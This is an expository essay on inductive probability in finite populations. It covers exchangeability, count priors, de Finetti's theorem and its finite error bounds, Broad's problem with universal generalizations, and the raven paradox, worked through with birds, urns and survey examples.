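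Carnap's parameter λ solves only part of the problem. If the analyst keeps all 5^30 kinds but sets λ = 5, she has five imaginary respondents, one for each answer to the question, and the probability of "very happy" is again 601/1005. But the same rule gives a probability of about 1000/1005 that the next person will repeat some earlier respondent's answers to all 30 questions. Setting λ to 5^30 avoids that absurd result but brings the probability of "very happy" back to 1/5. The difficulty lies in the sufficientness postulate, which ignores that two different sets of answers can match on 29 of the 30 questions.

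Rougier advises presenting survey results one question at a time, as is customary, but showing the add-one predictions in place of the raw proportions. This works well for each question separately, but an analyst who wants to predict how the answers to several questions go together needs a prior that accounts for similarities between kinds.

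## Can exchangeable individuals teach us nothing about one another?

The rule of succession requires an assumption about the counts as well as exchangeability. Under other assumptions about the counts, seeing a black bird can leave the probability that another is black unchanged, or even lower it. The table compares four count priors, each of which gives every bird probability 1/2 of being black before the reasoner sees that A is black.

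| What she believes beforehand | w_0 | w_1 | w_2 | w_3 | w_4 | Probability that B is black, once A is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 descriptions are equally probable | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| All five counts are equally probable | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 2/3 |
| Exactly two birds are black | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| The birds are all alike | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

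The last column is the probability that A and B are both black, w_4 + w_3/2 + w_2/6, divided by 1/2. The birds are exchangeable in every row, so she cannot tell from exchangeability alone whether seeing one black bird should make her expect more.

### Why equally probable descriptions block learning

When all 16 descriptions are equally probable, the birds are independent, so no observation changes the probability for an unseen bird. The same is true in a population of any size. After any sample, the descriptions consistent with it can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in whether the next individual has the property. The two are equally probable, so the probability that the next individual has the property is 1/2, whatever the sample contained.

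Predictions can also stay fixed at a number other than 1/2. If each bird is black with probability 0.3, independently of the others, a description with k black birds has probability 0.3^k × 0.7^(4 − k). This depends only on k, so the birds are exchangeable, but every prediction remains 0.3. In general, when N individuals independently have the property with a known probability p, the count has a *binomial distribution*:

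P(K = k) = C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k).

*Elementary parameter estimation*, a set of notes on the physicist E. T. Jaynes's probability textbook, contrasts this prior with the equally probable counts that result when every value of p is equally probable, as in Laplace's model. So the reasoner in the first row of the table acts as if she knew the chance was 1/2, and the one in the second row acts as if she had no idea what it was.

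Giving every description of the population the same probability implies a firm opinion about how many members have the property, though it may look like an admission of ignorance. In a population of 10,000, someone who does this is about 96% sure, before examining anyone, that between 4,900 and 5,100 members have the property. If she then examined 1,000 members and all of them had it, she would still expect half of the other 9,000 to have it.

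She would, however, revise her opinion about the population as a whole. This distinction caused a dispute in industrial quality control, and Barnett (1991) tried to settle it in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*. The dispute concerned a factory that ships its items in lots and produces defective ones at a steady, known rate. An inspector tests a sample from each lot. In 1943 the statistician Alexander Mood showed that the number of defective items in the sample is independent of the number in the rest of the lot. Allison and Ude later inferred that a sample contains no information about the lot. Barnett replied that it does, because the sample is part of the lot.

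Suppose 3% of items are defective, a lot has 100 items and the inspector tests ten. The other 90 contain 2.7 defective items on average, whatever the test shows. The expected number in the whole lot is therefore 4.7 if the inspector finds two defective items and 2.7 if the inspector finds none. Barnett agreed with Mood that it makes no sense to use the sample to decide whether to inspect the remainder. In the same way, when all descriptions of A, B, C and D are equally probable, seeing that A and B are black raises the expected number of black individuals from 2 to 3, but C and D each still have probability 1/2 of being black.

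### Carnap's two measures

Carnap considered the first two priors in the table, one giving equal probability to every state-description and the other to every *structure-description*. A structure-description is a statement of how many individuals are of each kind, but not which ones. With a single property, it is just a statement of the count. Carnap chose to give equal probability to every structure-description.

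Carnap admitted that the first option is simpler to define and at first looks just as plausible. He thought that Ludwig Wittgenstein had proposed it in the *Tractatus* without examining its consequences. To show what was wrong with it, Carnap imagined 101 individuals, 100 of which have been observed. The observations leave only two descriptions, one in which the last individual has the property and one in which it does not. The table also gives the corresponding predictions for equal counts.

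| Observed individuals with the property | Prediction with equal descriptions | Prediction with equal counts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Carnap wrote that adopting the first measure would mean resolving "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". He thought this contradicted the basic principle of all inductive reasoning.

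This is a good reason for anyone who already wants to learn from experience, but it exposes Carnap to the objection that he built learning into his measure. He conceded that equal counts are justified only by their consequences, mainly that predictions follow the sample, and not by anything immediately recognizable in the definition. Someone who doubts that observed cases are a guide to unobserved ones will not be persuaded by a measure chosen because it treats them as a guide.

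The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes giving every count the same probability as a bias toward uniformity. With 101 individuals, the description in which all have the property is about 2 × 10^29 times as probable as any particular description in which 50 do. Carnap presented this bias as an advantage. Philosophers had tried to support induction with a metaphysical principle that nature is uniform, and he replaced that principle with a requirement on the measure of confirmation. The requirement is still an assumption, though an explicit one.

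Giving every description equal probability also assumes something about the individuals, that they are independent. Every count prior involves some assumption of this kind, so the objection does not favor one measure over the other. It shows only that Carnap's measure cannot prove that we should learn from experience.

Neither measure does better in every possible population. Carnap pointed out that, for any two inductive methods, each does better than the other under some descriptions. We can compare the two measures by the probability each gave in advance to the description that turns out to be true. For the four birds, equal counts do better only if all four are alike, when they give the true description a probability of 1/5 and equal descriptions give it 1/16. With 101 individuals, equal counts do better whenever at most 40 or at least 61 have the property. Equal descriptions do better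 between those limits, where about 95% of all the descriptions fall, but that percentage is a reason to expect such a population only for someone who already considers the descriptions equally probable.

### A test for any count prior

Whether one positive case raises the probability of another depends on how spread out the count prior is. The usual measure of spread is the *variance*, the expected squared distance of the count from its average. We can calculate it from p, the prior probability that a given individual has the property, and q, the prior probability that two given individuals both have it.

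As before, X_i is 1 if individual i has the property and 0 otherwise, so K is the sum of the X_i. Multiplying out K² gives N terms of the form X_i × X_i, each equal to X_i, and N(N − 1) terms of the form X_i × X_j, each equal to 1 only if both individuals have the property. The expected value of K² is therefore Np + N(N − 1)q. Subtracting the square of the expected count, Np, gives

Var(K) = Np + N(N − 1)q − N²p².

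For independent individuals q = p², and the variance is Np(1 − p), the binomial value. In general, the difference from that value is

Var(K) − Np(1 − p) = N(N − 1)(q − p²).

After one positive case, the probability that the next individual has the property is q/p. Dividing by N(N − 1)p and rearranging gives

P(next has the property | one has it) = p + [Var(K) − Np(1 − p)] / [N(N − 1)p].

So one positive case raises the probability of the next exactly when the variance of the count is greater than Np(1 − p). If the variance is smaller, a positive case lowers the probability, and if the two are equal, it makes no difference.

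For the four birds, Np(1 − p) = 1. If every description is equally probable, the variance is 1 and the probability stays at 1/2. If every count is equally probable, the variance is 2 and the probability rises to 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. If we know that exactly two birds are black, the variance is 0 and the probability falls to 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. If the birds are all alike, the variance is 4 and the probability rises to 1.

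A black bird has two effects on the prediction. It is evidence that the population contains many black birds, but it also leaves one fewer among those still unexamined. The first effect is stronger when the reasoner is very unsure of the count. Suppose an island has 100 birds and she expects 50 of them to be black. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, shows how uncertain she is:

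| Standard deviation of the count | Probability that the next bird is black, after one black bird |
|---|---|
| 0 (she knows that exactly 50 are black) | 0.495 |
| 5 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.515 |
| 29 (all counts equally probable) | 0.667 |

In a population of 10,000, the two effects balance when the standard deviation is 50, or 0.5% of the population. So even someone with a fairly precise estimate of the composition will usually have something to learn, though a single bird will barely change her prediction.

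An inspector can usually learn something about the rest of a factory lot from a sample. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, assumed that the defect rate varies from lot to lot, and wrote that in his experience a *beta-binomial* distribution describes most lots rather well. This is a binomial distribution whose chance p itself varies, and it is also the count prior behind Carnap's continuum. As a simpler example, suppose half the lots come from a process with a 1% defect rate and half from one with a 5% rate. The average is still 3%. But after finding two defective items in a sample of ten, the inspector should expect about 4.3 more among the other 90, compared with 2.3 if the sample had none, so the sample now helps to decide whether the rest is worth inspecting.

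The test applies to one observation at a time. Suppose the reasoner assigns a probability of 0.4 to there being no black birds and 0.6 to there being two. The variance of the count is 0.96, which is above the binomial value of 0.84, so observing one black bird raises the probability that the next is black from 0.30 to 0.33. Observing a second lowers it to 0, because there are never more than two. To find the effect of a later observation, she has to apply the test again to the unexamined birds, using her updated probabilities.

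Even when the variance equals the binomial value, she can learn something from several observations that she could not learn from one. Suppose she gives probability 1/8 to each of the eight descriptions with an even number of black birds. The variance is then 1, and seeing the first bird, or the first two, does not change her prediction about any single remaining bird. After seeing three, however, she can be certain of the fourth bird's color, because the number of black birds must be even.

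### When each black bird makes the next less likely

If the reasoner knows the count K, she doesn't have to average over possible counts. Her prediction is the fraction of the unexamined individuals that have the property:

P(next has the property) = (K − r)/(N − n).

Each positive case lowers this fraction and each negative case raises it, as long as both kinds remain. If two of the four birds are black and the first one she examines is not, the probability that C is black rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

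Once the count is known, the prior over the count no longer matters, so even someone who began by giving every description equal probability will reason this way. She treated the birds as independent until she learned the count.

In a finite population, observing a positive case can lower the probability of the next, even if every description has positive probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia states that symmetry rules this out, but that is true only for infinite sequences. For example, the number of black birds in a population of four might be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.05. Every description is then possible, yet observing one black bird lowers the probability that the next is black from 0.50 to 0.43.

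Because a variance cannot be negative, one positive case can lower the probability that another individual is positive by at most (1 − p)/(N − 1). Kerns and Székely derive the equivalent limit on negative correlation. With p = 1/2, the largest possible drop is 1/2 for two birds, 1/6 for four, and about 0.0005 for a thousand.

Reasoning from a known composition is right when the reasoner has the total from a reliable source and examines no individual twice. A card player who has seen one ace dealt from a full deck should lower the probability that the next card is an ace from 4/52 to 3/51. A gambler who thinks tails is due after a run of heads is mistaken, because the coin has no fixed stock of heads to run out.

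*Elementary Sampling Theory*, a chapter of Jaynes's textbook, considers many urns with identical contents, where each draw comes from a fresh urn. If we know the contents, the draws are independent, because no draw removes a ball from the next urn. If we don't know them, we learn something about the other urns from every draw, even though the draw has no physical effect on them. When we instead draw repeatedly from one urn of known contents, without replacement, each red ball drawn makes red less likely on the next draw.

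In practice, a reasoner may have a total that she trusts but not completely. Suppose the warden's register lists two of the four birds as black. She gives a 90% probability to the register's being right, and otherwise considers all five counts equally probable. Her count prior is then 0.92 for two black birds and 0.02 for each other count. If she examines the birds in order and they keep turning out black, her predictions are:

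| Birds seen to be black | Probability that the next bird is black |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| A | 0.37 |
| A and B | 0.14 |
| A, B and C | 0.80 |

The first two black birds are all the black birds she expected from the register. The third proves the register wrong, so she falls back on a prior that gives each possible number of black birds the same probability, and the probability that D is black jumps to 4/5, as the rule of succession gives.

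## When can a finite population be treated as part of an infinite sequence?

Laplace assumed an infinite sequence of trials with an unknown chance, and his predictions for the birds match those of someone who considers all five counts equally probable. Many other priors over the count don't match any model of this kind. De Finetti proved a theorem in the 1930s that shows which ones do.

An infinite sequence is exchangeable if every finite group of its members is exchangeable. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, state the theorem for individuals that either have a property or lack it. For every infinite exchangeable sequence there is exactly one probability distribution μ over the numbers p between 0 and 1 such that

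P(r particular individuals have the property and s others lack it) = ∫ p^r (1 − p)^s dμ(p).

The expression inside the integral is the probability of the same outcomes in independent trials, each with chance p of success. The integral averages this probability over the possible values of p, so the distribution is a *mixture of independent trials*. The reasoner's probabilities are those she would have for tosses of a coin of unknown bias, with μ as her prior for the bias. If μ is uniform, this is Laplace's model.

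### What the unknown chance replaces

The infinite theorem uses the chance p instead of the count, μ instead of the count prior, and independent trials instead of draws without replacement. De Finetti derived it from the finite theorem by letting the population grow without limit, as Di Cecco (2009) recounts in *On the extendibility of partially and Markov exchangeable binary sequences*. Suppose three quarters of the birds are known to be black. The probability that A and B are both black is 0.5 in a population of four birds, 0.558 in a population of 40 and 0.562 in a population of 400. The limit is (3/4)² = 0.5625, the value for independent trials.

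The reasoner can learn the count by looking at every bird, but can't learn p exactly from any finite number of birds. If μ is uniform and all four birds turn out to be black, the count is certainly 4, but the expected value of p is only 5/6, because p also covers hypothetical birds beyond those four. The difference can matter in a survey. In the earlier population of 100, where 28 of the 40 examined members had the property, the standard deviation of the population proportion was about 0.055, while that of p is about 0.071. An analyst who reports 0.071 as the uncertainty about the population proportion overstates it.

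### One red ball and one blue ball

An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, and someone draws both. Red then blue has probability 1/2, and so does blue then red, so the two draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of independent trials gives these probabilities. In such a mixture, each trial has the same chance p of red, and p has a distribution μ. Two reds and two blues are both impossible here, so the averages of p² and (1 − p)² over μ would both have to be 0. The first requires p = 0 with probability 1 and the second requires p = 1 with probability 1, so no μ satisfies both.

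Kerns and Székely explain the failure by proving that a mixture of independent trials never has negative correlation. In a mixture, the probability that A is black is the average of p, written E(p), and the probability that A and B are both black is E(p²). The covariance of the two is therefore

P(A and B are black) − P(A is black) × P(B is black) = E(p²) − E(p)²,

which is the variance of p. A variance is never negative, so in an infinite model one black bird can't make another less likely. In the urn, a red first ball makes a red second ball impossible.

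Kerns and Székely also show that the formula always works for a finite population if some weights are allowed to be negative. For the two balls, weights of −1/2 on p = 0, 2 on p = 1/2 and −1/2 on p = 1 give the right probabilities. The probability of two reds, for instance, is 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 × 1 = 0. Negative weights are useful in proofs, but they can't be interpreted as degrees of belief in values of p.

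### Adding birds to the population

Exchangeable probabilities for N individuals are *extendible* if they could be part of exchangeable probabilities for a larger collection. Konstantopoulos and Yuan (2015), in *On the extendibility of finitely exchangeable probability measures*, distinguish extension to some larger finite number from extension to an infinite sequence. They note that if a population is mixed and the count of each kind is known, its probabilities cannot be extended to even one more individual. Suppose the reasoner knows that exactly two of the four birds are black. If a fifth bird, E, were exchangeable with the others, any four of the five would have to include exactly two black birds. Replacing A with E would leave the count at two, so E would have to be the same color as A, and likewise the same color as B, C and D. All the birds would then have the same color, which contradicts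 what she knows.

Less extreme opinions can also block an extension. In an infinite model, exactly two of the four birds are black with probability 6p²(1 − p)² for a given p. This is never more than 0.375, its value at p = 1/2, and averaging over p can't raise it above that. Larger finite populations impose similar limits:

| Size of the exchangeable population that includes A, B, C and D | Highest possible probability that exactly two of the four are black |
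|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.476 |
| 100 | 0.383 |
| Infinite | 0.375 |

One of the earlier priors for four birds gave the probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.05 to counts of 0 to 4 black birds. Under this prior, seeing one black bird lowered the probability that the next is black from 0.50 to 0.43, a drop small enough to be possible in a population of up to eight birds. But the prior can't be extended even to five exchangeable birds, because the probability that exactly two of the four are black could then be at most 0.60, and here it is 0.70.

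### Ruling out a single count

Positive correlation doesn't guarantee an infinite model either. Iglesias and colleagues consider a reasoner who rules out a count of 0 and gives every other count some probability. Suppose the warden guarantees that at least one of the four birds is black, and she gives counts 1, 2, 3 and 4 a probability of 1/4 each. The first black bird she sees raises the probability that the next is black from 0.625 to 0.667. Yet an infinite model would need

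0 = P(K = 0) = ∫ (1 − p)^4 dμ(p),

which puts all of μ on p = 1 and makes it certain that all four birds are black. She gives that only a probability of 1/4.

The same argument applies to any other missing count, since every p strictly between 0 and 1 gives all the counts positive probability. An infinite model therefore allows either every count or no counts other than 0 and N. A prior that allows every count may still not come from an infinite model, as the table shows. Iglesias and colleagues identify the general question of which count priors come from some μ as a version of a classical problem in analysis, which is to find a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with given averages of p, p², p³ and so on.

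They take such cases as a reason to work with the count directly. The error from using the infinite model anyway depends on the sample and the population. The warden's guarantee that at least one bird is black affects the reasoner's predictions only until she sees a black bird. After that, she would rule out a count of 0 anyway, so her predictions are the same as if she had started with all five counts equally probable. If A and B are not black, the guarantee raises the probability that C is black from 1/4 to 5/8. With 1,000 birds instead of four and none black among the first ten, it raises the probability for the next bird only from 0.0833 to 0.0843.

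### How large the error can be

In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Persi Diaconis and David Freedman found a general limit on the error. Take m members of an exchangeable population of N, where each member is of one of c kinds. The distance between the reasoner's probabilities for these m and the nearest mixture of independent trials is at most

2cm/N.

Diaconis and Freedman write k for m and n for N, so the bound usually appears as 2ck/n. If the number of kinds is unlimited, the distance is at most m(m − 1)/N.

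The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of every possible result for the m individuals. It is twice the largest difference in probability for any single statement about them, and it can't exceed 2. Gavalakis and colleagues use this convention when they report the bound. Johnson, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2025), in *Relative entropy bounds for sampling with and without replacement*, define the distance as half this sum and quote the same result as ck/n.

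For ten birds out of 1,000, each black or not, the bound is 2 × 2 × 10/1,000 = 0.04. So some infinite model gives every statement about the ten birds a probability within 0.02, half the bound, of the reasoner's own.

The proof compares drawing with and without replacement. Given the count K, the ten birds are like ten balls drawn from an urn without replacement. The mixture uses the same prior on the count, but each ball is returned before the next draw, so the draws are independent given K, with p = K/N. If the two methods give similar probabilities for every urn, their averages over the urns are also similar.

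A simpler argument of Freedman's, which Gavalakis and colleagues extend, gives a cruder bound. In ten draws with replacement from 1,000 balls, the probability that no ball comes up twice is

(1,000 × 999 × ... × 991)/1,000^10 = 0.956.

When no ball repeats, the result has the same probabilities as a draw without replacement. The mixture's probability for any statement is therefore at least 0.956 times the reasoner's, so the two differ by at most 0.044. These bounds hold for any number of kinds, even if every bird is a different color.

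The actual error is often much smaller than either bound. If the reasoner knows that exactly 500 of the 1,000 birds are black, the probability that four, five or six of the ten are black is 0.659, compared with 0.656 for independent trials with chance 1/2. No other statement about the ten gives a larger difference.

### Sharper bounds

Later work measures the error by *relative entropy*. For each possible result, take the logarithm of the reasoner's probability divided by the mixture's, then average these logarithms using her probabilities. The answer is 0 if the two assignments agree and positive otherwise. Johnson and colleagues combined a 1978 result on sampling by A. J. Stam with the convexity of relative entropy, which means that mixing urns of different composition can't raise it above its average for the separate urns. They showed that the relative entropy is at most

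(c − 1)m(m − 1) / [2(N − 1)(N − m + 1)].

For the ten birds, this is about 0.000045. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in any statement's probability to the square root of half the relative entropy, or about 0.005 here. That is a quarter of Diaconis and Freedman's bound of 0.02 and only twice the actual error in the example with 500 black birds.

Gavalakis and colleagues add bounds that don't depend on the number of kinds. One is the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability of no repeats, which is about 0.045 when ten are drawn from 1,000. No smaller bound holds in general, because a population whose members are all known to be different reaches this one.

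Two papers from 2026 bound the error more strictly. If the mixture's probabilities are only guaranteed to be within 0.02 of the reasoner's, the mixture might give probability 0 to a statement to which she gives 0.001. *Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure* (Ye, Bergh and Datta, 2026) proves a result about quantum systems that also covers ordinary exchangeable individuals. For some mixture, the probability of every statement about the m individuals is at least 1 − cm/N times the reasoner's. With m = 100 birds out of N = 1,000 and c = 2 kinds, this factor is 0.8, while the argument from repeated balls gives only 0.006. The result gives no upper bound of this kind, so the mixture may still give positive probability to something she knows to be impossible.

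Han and Niles-Weed (2026), in *Elementary Symmetric Polynomial Inequalities for Centered Vectors and Matrices*, use the chi-square distance, which divides each squared difference by the mixture's probability and adds up the results. They show that this distance shrinks in proportion to m²/N² when the number of kinds is fixed and m is a small enough part of the population. Their bound contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to calculate the error for a particular population.

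### When the shortcut is safe

For a yes-or-no property, the relative-entropy bound limits the error in any probability to roughly m/(2N) when m is small compared with N. If a question involves no more than 2% of the population, the error is at most about one percentage point.

The number m must include every individual the question is about, whether already observed or still to be predicted. If the question is about one more bird after a sample of nine, m is 10. If it is about the composition of the whole population, m is N, however small the sample, and the bounds are useless. An analyst who wants the population total should use the finite formulas, or at least a μ that reproduces her count prior exactly.

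The error in a prediction can also exceed these bounds, because predictions are conditional on the sample. If every unconditional probability is accurate to within δ, a prediction given evidence E is accurate to within δ/P(E). For the ten birds δ is 0.005, so after a sample count that had probability 0.1, the prediction for the next bird could be wrong by up to 0.05. After a very improbable sample, this limit is too large to be useful. Someone who has seen all four aces dealt from a full deck knows that the next card isn't an ace, but a model of independent trials with chance 4/52 still gives an ace a probability of about 0.08.

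The population in a large survey can usually be treated as part of an infinite sequence. Suppose 1,000 of ten million voters answer a question with five possible answers, and an analyst wants to predict one more voter's answer. The relative-entropy bound limits the error in unconditional probabilities to about 0.0001. If she instead treats each combination of answers to 30 such questions as a separate kind, the bound that depends on the number of kinds is too large to be useful, but the argument from repeated balls still limits the error to about 0.05.

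Some count priors come exactly from infinite models, even for four birds. These include the prior that makes all counts equally probable and the priors behind Carnap's continuum with positive λ. For other priors, Iglesias and colleagues see little reason to look for an infinite model unless it makes the calculation easier. With four birds it doesn't, and the general bound doesn't show that the approximation is close. For all four birds, the bound 2cm/N is 4, twice the largest possible distance.

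## Can a sample make it probable that every individual has the property?

Suppose an island has 1,000 birds, and a reasoner has examined 100 of them, all black. If she began by treating every possible number of black birds, from 0 to 1,000, as equally probable, then by the rule of succession the probability that the next bird is black is 0.99. But the probability that all 1,000 are black is 0.10.

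The second figure comes from a result that Broad published in 1918. With equal count priors, all N individuals have the property with probability 1/(N + 1), and all n members of a sample have it with probability 1/(n + 1). If the whole population has it, the sample is certain to, so Bayes' rule gives

P(all N have it | all n examined have it) = [1 × 1/(N + 1)] / [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(N + 1).

For the four birds, after A and B turn out to be black, this is 3/5, the same 0.6 as before. Zabell derives the formula this way, but a later passage in the article misprints the denominator as N + 2. That can't be right, because it would leave some doubt even after she had examined every individual.

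The two figures for the island are consistent. To get from the next bird to all 900 remaining birds, she multiplies 900 predictions, each a little below 1:

101/102 × 102/103 × ... × 1000/1001 = 101/1001.

| Statement, after 100 black birds out of 100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| The next bird is black | 0.990 |
| The next 10 are black | 0.910 |
| The next 101 are black | 0.500 |
| All 900 remaining birds are black | 0.101 |
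| At least 950 of the 1,000 birds are black | 0.996 |

So she is almost certain that exceptions are rare, and fairly confident that there are some.

### Why this looked like a defeat

Laplace's followers had hoped to use probability to justify induction, and many inductive conclusions are about all cases, not just the next one. On Broad's formula, an observer must examine about half the population before a generalization about it is as likely to be true as false. In an infinite sequence, the generalization has probability zero, however many favorable cases the observer has seen. Zabell traces this objection back at least to the philosopher J. J. Fries in 1842, and reports that Broad's contemporaries saw the result as a serious setback.

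The probability is even lower if she divides the birds into more kinds. If she distinguishes black, white and brown, and starts with equally probable histograms, then after she observes 100 black birds, the probability that all 1,000 are black is only about 0.01.

Zabell traces the problem to the prior. Treating every possible count as equally probable gives "all 1,000 are black" a prior probability of only 1/1001, even though this treatment may look neutral. The sample multiplies that probability by 101, a large increase from a very low starting point.

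### Accepting the low probability

One reply is that the formula is right and we are too confident in generalizations. Richard Price, who published Bayes's essay, took this position, as did Laplace in 1774. De Morgan wrote in 1838 that no finite experience makes it at all probable that the future will match the past "in all time to come".

In a passage from 1847 that Wagenmakers and colleagues quote, De Morgan considered a case in which 100 instances have been examined and 1,000 remain. He calculated odds of 1,000 to 101 against all the remaining instances being like the first 100. He admitted that this is "at variance with all our notions", but thought it as rational as any other result of the theory.

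This reply is adequate for someone who only needs predictions about a few more birds, since those remain highly probable, but it doesn't explain why people trust some generalizations much more than others. De Morgan's own explanation was that a single instance can persuade people who already believe that uniform laws govern a phenomenon as much as many instances would without that belief. But someone with that belief shouldn't start with equal count priors.

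### Giving the generalization its own weight

In 1919, a year after Broad's paper, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed changing the prior to reserve some probability for the generalization, instead of treating it as one count among many.

Let g be the prior probability that all N individuals have the property, and spread the remaining 1 − g evenly over the other N counts. If the generalization is false, a sample of n favorable cases then has probability (N − n)/[N(n + 1)]. If it is true, the sample is certain. The odds on the generalization after the sample are therefore

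g/(1 − g) × N(n + 1)/(N − n).

With g = 0.1, N = 1,000 and n = 100, the odds that every bird is black are 1/9 × 112.2, or about 12.5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.93. The probability that the next bird is black is 0.999.

| Birds examined, all black | P(all 1,000 are black), equal counts | P(all 1,000 are black), weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
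| 500 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The size of the population now makes little difference. With a million birds instead of 1,000, the probability that all are black falls only from 0.93 to 0.92. It would be 0.0001 if she had started by giving every possible number of black birds the same probability. If she later sees a bird that isn't black, the extra weight she gave the generalization no longer matters, and her probabilities are the same as if she had started without it.

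In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the case g = 1/2 for an infinite sequence. After n favorable cases, the generalization has probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). The rule of succession gives the same probability for the next case alone. Wagenmakers and colleagues calculate that, after ten favorable cases, the probability that the next eleven are also favorable is 1/2 on Laplace's prior and 23/24 on Haldane's. In 1933 Jeffreys proposed a similar prior for finite populations, with a third of the probability on "all", a third on "none" and a third on everything in between.

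But the 0.93 depends heavily on the prior. If exactly 999 of the 1,000 are black, a sample of 100 misses the exception with probability 0.9, so the observations favor "all" over "all but one" by a ratio of only 10 to 9. The reasoner ends up thinking "all" about 123 times as probable as "all but one" because she thought it 111 times as probable before she looked. She needs a reason other than the sample for that initial preference, such as a known mechanism that would leave no exceptions.

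Francis Edgeworth made the same point in a review of Keynes, writing that pure induction must get the generalization's initial probability from "some other source than the instances examined". Zabell accepts this but doesn't see it as an objection to the remedy, because a prior without the extra weight isn't neutral either. For an infinite sequence, Laplace's prior amounts to certainty that the generalization is false.

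### White shoes and black ravens

So far the population has consisted only of birds whose color was in question. But "all ravens are black" is also a statement about everything else, since it implies that nothing non-black is a raven. This leads to the raven paradox.

The raven paradox has two premises. The first, *Nicod's condition*, is that a thing that is both F and G supports the generalization that every F is G. The second, the *equivalence condition*, is that whatever supports a statement also supports any logically equivalent one. A white shoe is a non-black thing that isn't a raven, so it supports "every non-black thing is a non-raven". That is logically equivalent to "all ravens are black", so the shoe seems to be evidence about the color of ravens.

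The philosopher Carl Hempel usually gets the credit for the raven paradox. Vranas (2003) reports in *Hempel's Raven Paradox* that the logician Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum published it in 1940, three years before Hempel did, and attributed it to him. Suppes thinks she was probably also the first to treat it in Bayesian terms (*A Bayesian Approach to the Paradoxes of Confirmation*).

In a finite population, the question depends on the numbers of black ravens, non-black ravens, other black things and other non-black things. Let H be the hypothesis that there are no non-black ravens, and say that an observation *supports* H if it raises H's probability. If the reasoner picks one of N objects at random, the probability that it is of a given kind is the number of objects of that kind divided by N. By Bayes' rule, finding a black raven or a non-black non-raven supports H exactly when she expects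 more objects of that kind if H is true than if it is false.

Suppose a population has 1,000 objects. If H is false, it consists of 5 black ravens, 5 non-black ravens, 190 other black things and 800 other non-black things. The table shows four opinions about what the population contains if H is true, each with a prior probability of 0.5 for H.

| How the population differs if H is true | Black ravens | Other black things | Other non-black things | P(H) after a non-black non-raven | P(H) after a black raven |
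|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the color of five ravens differs | 10 | 190 | 800 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Same number of ravens and of black things | 10 | 185 | 805 | 0.502 | 0.667 |
| Many more other things are black | 10 | 290 | 700 | 0.467 | 0.667 |
| Far fewer ravens | 2 | 190 | 808 | 0.502 | 0.286 |

A white shoe can support H, count against it or make no difference. In the last row, even a black raven counts against H, because ravens of any color are rarer if H is true.

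In *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*, Good (1967) used an example of this last kind against Nicod's condition. A reasoner knows she lives in one of two worlds. One has 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world. If the two worlds were equally probable beforehand, picking a black raven lowers the probability that all ravens are black from 0.5 to 0.09.

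Hempel replied in *The White Shoe* (1967) that Good's argument fails. As Fitelson and Hawthorne (2010) explain in *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens*, he objected that Good's example supplies background information, when he had meant to ask what a black raven shows without any. Good then imagined a newborn baby of unlimited intelligence who thinks that ravens probably don't exist. If there are none, "all ravens are black" is trivially true, so finding even a black one would make the baby less sure that all ravens are black. Fitelson and Hawthorne find this example unconvincing, but they credit Patrick Maher with a rigorous counterexample in Carnap's style. In any case, a reasoner with a prior over the four counts already has an expectation about how many ravens there are.

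### How the object was picked

The same white shoe can also have different effects depending on how it came to her attention. Take the table's first opinion, on which H makes no difference to anything except the color of five ravens:

| What she picks at random | What she finds | P(H) afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Any object | It is a non-black non-raven | 0.500 |
| A non-black object | It is not a raven | 0.502 |
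| An object that is not a raven | It is not black | 0.500 |
| A raven | It is black | 0.667 |

Picking a non-black object tests H, because the object could have been a non-black raven. Finding that it is not a raven supports H only slightly, because only 5 of the 805 non-black things would be ravens if H were false. But the support accumulates with more tests, and someone who examined every non-black thing in the population and found no ravens would know that all the ravens were black without having seen a raven.

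When she picks something she already knows is not a raven, the pick can't turn up a counterexample. Its color then matters only if she thinks the colors of ravens and other things are connected. Suppose she knows that birds A and B are ravens and that C and D are not, and then sees that C isn't black. Three of the earlier count priors give three different results:

| Prior for the number of black birds | P(A and B are black) before | P(A and B are black) after |
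|---|---|---|
| All descriptions equally probable | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All counts equally probable | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Exactly two are black | 0.17 | 0.33 |

If she gives equal probability to each possible number of black birds among the four, learning that C is not black makes the others less likely to be black. But if she knows that exactly two are black, it makes the others more likely to be black, because both black birds must be among the remaining three.

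Fitelson and Hawthorne distinguish learning that an object is a non-black non-raven from learning that a known non-raven is non-black. They think Hempel had this distinction in mind when he explained why the paradox seems absurd, though his own theory of confirmation could not express it. They also cite Maher's result that, for a class of probabilities modeled on Carnap's, the color of a known non-raven is irrelevant to H.

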